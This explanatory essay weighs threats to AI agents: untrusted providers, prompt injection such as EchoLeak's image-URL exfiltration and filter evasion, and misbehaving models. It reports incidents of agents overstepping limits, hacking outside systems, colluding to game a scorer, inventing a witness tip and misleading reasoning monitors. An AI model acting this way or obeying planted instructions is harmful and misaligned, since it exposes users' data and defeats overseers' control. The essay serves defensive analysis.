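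Self-hosting does less to protect integrity, because someone else still trained the model. The company can test the model more reliably than a service that may change overnight, but Rescorla warns that a developer could build a model that behaves normally in tests and maliciously in use. Something the agent reads later could trigger the malicious behavior. A company that takes this risk seriously has to check what the model produces, for example by reviewing the code it writes as if a stranger had contributed it.

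Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a hosted model without having to trust its provider. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and whose memory it encrypts. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. If that program matches the expected one, the software encrypts the prompt with a key that only the isolated environment can use. The environment decrypts the prompt, runs the model on it, and encrypts the reply before sending it back.

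Axoflow warns that vendors also sell a weaker version in which the provider decrypts the prompt before it reaches the protected area. That version can keep the model's weights secret, but the provider can still read the customer's text. Running a model in the protected area usually slows it only slightly. Axoflow cites published tests of Nvidia's H100 chips in which the average slowdown was below ten percent, and often close to zero for large models.

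Even in the stronger version, the customer still has to trust the chipmaker, the system that issues and checks attestations, and the process that built the program. Chip vendors also don't claim to protect against side channels, which are leaks through timing or patterns of memory use, for example. Axoflow says that not even the cloud operator can read the protected memory, but Rescorla cites attacks that defeat most commercial attestation systems when the attacker has access to the hardware, as a provider or its cloud host does. An attestation also can't establish that a secret model gives correct answers, so it offers little protection against a model that its own developer has corrupted.

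Availability is limited too. Apple runs its Private Cloud Compute service this way and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but Axoflow found no public documentation on whether customers can buy it.

### Contracts, reputations and the record

The usual reply is that a major provider would be foolish to cheat. It has contracts with its business customers, competitors eager to win those customers, and a reputation that one proven betrayal could ruin. In 2026, customers complained about Anthropic's retention rule and the company retreated within three months, which gives this reply some support. Willison, a software developer and blogger, argued that OpenAI's fight against the 2025 court order fits poorly with the common belief that it trains on everything it receives, whatever it has promised. He also expected the order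 to hurt OpenAI commercially, because paying customers could move to providers whose retention policies still held.

Providers also limit their own staff's access to conversations. Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can read retained conversations from these models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled path, for example when automated systems flag something, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access.

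But concern for its reputation only deters a provider from conduct that somebody can discover. Customers noticed the retention rule because Anthropic announced it. If an employee copied a price list, or a product team studied how customers used an agent, the customer would probably never know. Contracts also don't bind a court, and a front company set up by a hostile state would care about its reputation only until it had what it wanted. The reply is therefore strongest against the fear that a large, established provider will openly break its terms for profit.

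The rulings, government orders and press reports described above document OpenAI keeping logs because a court ordered it to, and providers changing their terms by announcement, but none documents a major provider deliberately misusing a business customer's data. Accidental exposure of a provider's database would be a separate kind of failure, an ordinary leak. There is much less doubt about a provider's abilities, since it can read prompts while it processes them and can alter the replies.

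The absence of a documented case is weaker evidence than it would be for a burglary, because the victim's own records wouldn't show this kind of theft. A regulator, however, can demand internal records that a customer can't see. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that the demands ask about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Such demands open an investigation and aren't a finding of wrongdoing, but they could produce internal records that let outsiders compare a provider's promises with its conduct.

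## The case for defending against outsiders who plant instructions

Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can attempt prompt injection, whether by sending an email, editing a web page or filing a bug report, while very few people can betray the agent's owner from inside a model provider. The injector needs no password or access to the victim's systems. If the attack works, the agent carries out the injected instructions with the permissions its owner gave it.

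### Why planted instructions work

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *Living dangerously with Claude*). In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form meant for something harmless, such as a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text into its own command, and the database runs both. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

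Language models have no equivalent remedy. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read into one sequence of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in that text. A developer can label outside text, and a provider can train the model to disregard instructions inside the labels. But as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains, these measures change what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do.

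A model also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a developer who asks an agent to install a library usually wants it to follow the steps in the README. The agent has to distinguish the sentence that explains which command to run from the one that asks for the price list, and both are plain English in the same file. Willison's rule is to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's context has full control over what the agent does next, including which tools it uses.

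### From an email to lost data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how such an attack can get past several defences in a row. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs and can read its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the public disclosure.

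The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches the employee's messages and documents and loads the attacker's email into the model's context along with confidential files. Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions, but the email was worded as a business request to its human recipient, and the filter let it through.

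The email's instructions told Copilot to include an image in its answer and to put the most sensitive details it could find in the image's web address. Loading an image sends its address to a server, so whoever ran that server would receive the details. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The program displaying the answer then tried to load the image without a click from the employee.

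The program also loaded images only from approved addresses, which did not include the attacker's server. But they did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages on request, and it passed the program's request on to the attacker. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known use of it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, though the only known thefts took place in the researchers' own tests. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while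 the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

The same paper describes a related attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent made the visit from OpenAI's computers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and laptops might have had no record of the theft.

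### The lethal trifecta

Willison also coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three leaves an attacker with no data to steal, no way to plant instructions, or no way to send the data out.

In EchoLeak, a Copilot without access to internal files would have had little to reveal. A Copilot that ignored emails from outside the company would never have read the instructions. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft later added options to restrict Copilot's use of such emails. If the program hadn't loaded images from the web, the confidential details would have stayed on the employee's screen. But each of these restrictions also makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that can't read outside emails can't summarise a customer's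 emailed complaint.

Willison recommends cutting off outward communication, ideally with a sandbox, and warns that this is much harder than restricting access to files. EchoLeak illustrates the difficulty, because the data left through an approved Microsoft address. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service, because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an Anthropic account controlled by the attacker. The egress control allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, including uploading files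 to someone else's account.

The trifecta is also limited to theft, and an agent with no connection to the outside can still obey an instruction to delete its user's files. Separating the three ingredients within a single session may not be enough either, because many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in these notes takes effect again each time the agent starts. An agent might therefore pick up an instruction while browsing the web and act on it days later, when it has access to private data.

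### Practitioners who put injection first

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) divides the safety problems of coding agents into accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, and prompt injection. Willison calls prompt injection "the one I worry about more", and had predicted that 2026 would bring a security disaster for coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

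The chipmaker NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its guidance, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, calls indirect prompt injection "the primary threat" to coding agents. "Indirect" distinguishes instructions planted in content from instructions that a user types. The team treats three controls as mandatory:

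- The agent can't connect to arbitrary network addresses.
- It can't write files outside its working folder.
- It can't change its own configuration files, even inside that folder.

The last rule makes sense mainly as a defense against injectors rather than honest mistakes. Configuration files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so a single successful injection could use them to keep control after the session ends. NVIDIA also advises against remembering a user's approvals. A developer may have a good reason to let an agent edit a sensitive file once, but an injector could later exploit the same permission. Someone worried only about honest mistakes would probably find this rule needlessly annoying.

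The user of a coding agent gains little by tricking it, because they already have legitimate access to everything it can reach. In *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards*, Pelaseyed (2026) therefore criticises defenders who still think of the user as the attacker, an idea that comes from chatbots, whose users try to trick them into saying forbidden things. Pelaseyed's company profits from this view because it sells security for AI agents, but it also tests them. In one test, the agent was wary of installing unknown software until it saw a fake forum answer with many upvotes and a reputable-looking author.

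The best reason to rank injection above accidents is that attackers learn which requests an agent misreads and can exploit them deliberately. An agent that misreads one request in ten thousand by accident will keep making mistakes at about that rate, and most will do little harm. An attacker looks for a request that fails, uses it when it will do the most damage, and then uses it again. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the agent is tricked into stealing data, the theft may also be hard to spot afterwards, because the log records an agent with valid credentials making a permitted request.

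### How well models resist

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, each adjusted to the results of earlier ones. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of Gray Swan's tests, but a change in method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

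Claude models then did so well on that benchmark that Anthropic stopped using it. Its replacement draws on attacks from public competitions organised by Gray Swan. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. In September, on a larger version of the benchmark, the rates for Claude Fable 5.1 were 0.1% and 1.0%.

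Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026. The testers prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data. Claude Code ran in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex.

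If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But each scenario ran ten times, so the attempts were not fully independent. Based on the 72 scenarios alone, as many as 4% of similar ones could still contain an attack that works.

The attacks were also tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. With auto mode and other safeguards switched off, they succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. The test is therefore good evidence that attacks designed for an old model seldom work on its successors. It shows little about how much auto mode would help against attacks designed for the newer models, because almost none of these attacks succeeded even without it.

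Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode could catch an instruction to run a harmless-looking program from a malicious software package. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded, in small samples, against Opus 5 in auto mode.

### Small rates and large numbers

A defender might still worry about injections that succeed only 0.1% of the time. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents a day and 1% of them carry an injection. The agent then meets ten injections a day, and one succeeds every 100 days on average.

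| | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read per day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Injections met per day (1%) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected successes (0.1%) | 1 every 100 days | 10 per day |

A freelancer with one agent might accept this risk, especially if the agent has little worth stealing. A company with 1,000 such agents would expect ten successful attacks every day. To get back to one every 100 days, it would need a success rate of one in a million, far lower than a test with 720 attempts could confirm.

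The calculation assumes that each injection succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a company's agents often share the same model and settings, so a text that deceives one will probably deceive others. The same average could then mean months without a success, followed by hundreds on the day somebody finds a text that works.

### What a fixed test can't measure

A benchmark of known attacks measures what share of them succeed. An attacker can use attacks outside the benchmark and needs only one that works. The defender needs to know whether such an attack exists and how much effort it takes to find, and can't learn either from a low success rate on the benchmark.

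Anthropic makes the same point in Fable 5.1's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Its figures for Opus 5 illustrate this. When Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios to its benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, though some of the increase may come from other changes in the set-up. Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve with practice. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

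| Attack on Claude Opus 5 (with extended thinking) | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger version of Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger version, with a filter that checks incoming text | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The 2.68% was far too low to be an upper limit. The filter blocked most attempts but let some through in every scenario, so a patient attacker would eventually have succeeded in each one.

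Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life. Shade practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and 200 attempts would give the victim's defenders many chances to notice. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they are weaker when the attacker can buy the same product and practise on a private copy, because the victim sees none of the failed attempts.

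Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded less often, in 56.87% of attempts without the filter and 12.80% with it. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. It's unclear whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests it never received. Still, customers who buy access to Fable 5.1 get the safeguard and the older model with it.

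Specialists disagree about how much a partial defence is worth. Willison argues that a detector that doesn't work every time is "not a useful security defense at all", and would rather prevent a deceived agent from doing serious harm. Anthropic accepts that protection inside the model will never be complete, but uses it as one of several layers. Google's long-term view is similar. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. OpenAI has also conceded that injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

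### Injections found in the wild

EchoLeak, Shadowleak and the benchmarks are all the work of researchers, so they don't show whether criminals use prompt injection. Two large scans of the public web in 2026 checked whether they do.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They then excluded pages that only discussed the subject. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, including those found through two other search services. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

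Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the web archive on their own sites, and few came from thieves. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common type was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Most of the people who wrote these injections seem to have been defending their own websites against AI, which makes them nearly the opposite of the injector Willison and NVIDIA have in mind.

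The injections also seldom worked. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, probably because the structure shows whether a sentence is in a hidden comment or in the article.

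Google scanned the same public archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and some contained instructions for an agent to delete its user's files, but these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, however. Google doesn't give the underlying count, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

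The illustrative calculation assumed injections on one in 100 pages, but Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one in 124,000 of the archived pages. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random web pages a day would meet an injection about every four months and, at a success rate of 0.1%, obey one about every 340 years. Among 1,000 such agents, one would obey an injection about every four months, and the injection would most likely make it produce random numbers.

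But agents don't read a random sample of web pages, and attackers choose where to plant their instructions. About 1% of the résumés in the study Nordqvist described contained hidden instructions, because the applicants knew that software would read them and had something to gain. An attacker who wants a particular company's price list can email that company directly, as in EchoLeak. Neither scan covered private email or internal documents, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. Both scans also began by searching for familiar phrases, the kind of wording the EchoLeak email avoided to get past Microsoft's filter. The scans are therefore much more likely to detect pranks than careful attempts to steal data.

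Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Injection used to be difficult, and a deceived AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Agents are now capable enough to be worth attacking, and attackers can use their own agents to make attacks cheaper.

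## The case for defending against the model itself

An agent can send out the price list even if the provider keeps every promise and nobody has planted an instruction. If the agent uploaded the file to a public host because the job seemed to require it, the defender has to look at the model and at the people who gave it the job. Since July 2026, practitioners who distrust the model have been able to cite a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems with no outsider directing them. They disagree about what the case proves, partly because "the model is dangerous" can mean several things.

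### Mistakes, overeager actions and misaligned models

The mildest claim is that models make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026, gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. Almost everyone accepts that models make such mistakes, including Goel, whose threat model allows for them. To show that an action was a mistake, an investigator has to establish that the agent acted on a false assumption and that the action would have been acceptable if the assumption had been true.

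A stronger claim is that models knowingly go beyond what the user allowed in order to finish the user's task. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such overeager actions. One agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. Another tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside text-sharing service, which is very close to what happened to the price list. The evidence has to show that the action served the task and that the user had not authorised it. The lack of authorisation is often harder to show, because few users spell out everything an agent must not do.

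The most alarming claim is that a model pursues a goal of its own. Wu and colleagues design for this possibility, and some researchers believe recent incidents come close to it. An unauthorised action can't prove that a model has its own goal, since an overeager agent might do the same thing. An investigator would need behaviour that the assigned task doesn't explain, such as abandoning the task for something else or working towards the same end across unrelated tasks. In spring, Anthropic wrote of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice".

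Researchers also use "misaligned" in a wider sense. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, applied it to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributed this to misalignment because the models knew that users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway. By that standard, a model can be misaligned even if it works only on its assigned task, whereas by Anthropic's spring standard it would need some other goal.

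### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The investigators, who worked for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do next.

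OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and reached private databases and code. OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

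Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They already had a way to work out the secret code for any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI had not included the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the code.

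The chains of thought make it unlikely that the agents made an honest mistake. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to data after a third agent objected. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

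Overeagerness explains more, though it doesn't fit perfectly either. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and passing by tricking the scorer would have spoiled the measurement. The agents pursued the score at the expense of its purpose, which is reward hacking on a very large scale. But some also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, and one wrote, "We should obey collective."

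This self-sacrifice is the best evidence in the case that the agents had a goal beyond their assigned task, but there are less dramatic explanations. Some of the agents that volunteered believed they had already ruined their own scores. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained in some cases to collaborate with other agents, so they may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

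Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, considers the incident a serious warning. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares it with the reward hacking known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. By that comparison, Cotra places the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also expected in August that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. A commenter on the post suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information became useful ways to do it.

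The two interpretations predict different behavior from agents when no score is at stake, and the transcripts can't show which prediction is right. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, gives the commenter some support. The agents put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but worries about agents that do try.

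The inferred motives also deserve some caution. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators had no time to inspect the count of motives in detail.

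Few developers will run agents under such conditions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype not intended for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, is a public product.

### OpenAI's other published cases

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

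In one widely reported case, an agent got into a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates. The agent gained access on 18 June, without an account or password, and reached four government systems that month. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable".

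We know from the dates that the agent entered systems without permission and that OpenAI didn't notice for about two months, but we don't know the agent's motive. OpenAI's email listed a Medicare statistics page and a data file as affected. That would fit an agent that needed some figures to finish a task, though an agent with another purpose could have left the same traces on the server. The breach was the same for the Australian government either way, but the motive matters to a developer deciding whether clearer instructions would prevent another one.

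### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic changed its mind about its own models in less than six weeks. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of them had compromised real systems at three organisations during hacking exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, and thought Claude had attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation.

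On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the environment as simulated in its chain of thought. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

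Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It described this as biased reasoning, and the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task as recklessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributed the incidents to a false statement that the model had believed. Anthropic held that view in July but abandoned it because of the September experiments.

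In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks more like a mistake about whether it had permission, although a careful agent would have checked.

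When Anthropic said in spring that it saw no misaligned models in practice, it meant models with a goal of their own. It now also classes biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment, and it has raised its estimate of the harm a single-minded model can do. Its claim about independent goals still stands, because in September it again found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". It also found no coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The claim about goals is only about Claude and can't be extended to OpenAI's agents.

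Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) adds incidents from outside hacking exercises. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

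Most of these actions fit the overeager pattern, in which an agent meets an obstacle and finds a way past it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the contact fields empty. Even this is weak evidence of a hidden purpose, because an agent that was only trying to complete a form could have invented the statement. An invented witness statement would be a problem for the police either way.

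### Evidence against a model with its own goals

Google tested its Gemini 4 Argon model for something closer to the strongest claim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This matches the pattern at Anthropic, where models cheated or took risks to complete a task but showed no sign of working against their developers for other reasons.

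A clean test result is evidence only about situations like those tested. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do, because nobody had tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Google's result makes deliberate sabotage seem less likely in situations like those it tested, but it doesn't show what the model would do after two days on an impossible task, with hundreds of other agents offering help.

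Another reason for doubt is that the worst incidents occurred in exercises where OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to hack something and had removed safeguards that customers normally get. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and believes its own four would not have occurred if the exercises had been properly isolated. But accidental internet access can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

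Nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably. Anthropic admits that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude said it believed. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on the same kind of evidence, and they couldn't rerun the main model with altered evidence because OpenAI had shut it down. An agent may write about helping "the collective" without any lasting commitment to it, or give an innocent explanation of its own behaviour that is wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate how the underlying motives arose in training. Without such work, overeagerness remains the better supported explanation, mainly because it requires fewer assumptions.

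### Whether a model can be an adversary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that defenders don't need to know whether a model has an adversary's goals. It treats the model as an untrusted component and "neither assumes nor excludes" that the model is misaligned, games its tests or contains a backdoor. Operating systems already treat programs this way. They restrict even programs written by honest programmers, because any program may contain an error or fall under an attacker's control. Like Wu and colleagues, the paper calls for a separate mechanism to check every action, and this mechanism must be able to withstand attacks by the model.

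Defending against the model itself is practical because developers don't have to judge the model's motives first. When Anthropic changed its judgement of those motives in September, security that depended on the model's good behaviour would have had to change too, but a rule that keeps the agent away from outside systems would not have.

The objection is that a tool without wants can't be an enemy, so a harmful action is a fault whose cause engineers should find and remove. The incidents offer plenty of such causes. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems were in scope, and an exercise that was supposed to be offline was online. A team preoccupied with a scheming model could easily overlook these ordinary errors. The success of small corrections also supports this view. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it saw that it lacked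 authorisation, whereas a determined enemy would have attacked anyway.

Training can also reduce a fault in the model itself. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Distrusting the model also has drawbacks. If a developer has to approve every action, the approvals soon become a formality. Claude Code users accept 93% of the requests they see. Still, 30% is far too high to rely on training as a safeguard, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

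For many safeguards, the dispute is only about words. If the company's network blocks unknown file hosts, the agent can't upload the price list to one, whether it is confused, overeager or scheming. Anthropic's response to a dangerous action is to block it, whatever the cause. A developer who talks about faults and one who talks about adversaries could agree to give the agent a cloud key with narrow permissions and a short list of approved addresses.

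They are more likely to disagree about how thorough a safeguard has to be. Someone who expects faults protects the places where accidents usually happen, but an agent that keeps searching for a way forward will also reach places where accidents almost never happen. OpenAI had an early warning of this in late June, when agents gained administrator access to the internal service that others later used for messages. OpenAI investigated in early July, addressed the vulnerability, replaced the service with a fresh copy and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were leaving messages there again within a day, and by 13 July they had regained administrator access.

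The models needed only persistence to do this, not a goal of their own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to gaps in the barrier around shared services and rejects the conclusion that capable models can't be contained. So even a developer who regards the model as a faulty tool still has to test the barrier as if an attacker were looking for gaps.

The word also affects how much protection a second check provides. Engineers often use redundancy to protect against faults, because two independent components rarely fail at the same time. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. If the software company has one copy of a model review another copy's code, it should expect less protection than it would get if their errors were independent.

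Builders must also decide whether to believe the agent's explanations. A fault message from an ordinary tool is useful evidence, so someone who sees the agent as an ordinary tool may treat its reasoning as evidence too. Anthropic was already more suspicious in spring. It designed the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode to ignore the agent's own explanations, so that they couldn't lead to a bad decision. The Mythos 5 incident vindicated that choice. When Anthropic tested monitors that read the model's reasoning, they missed the incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. This could happen even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

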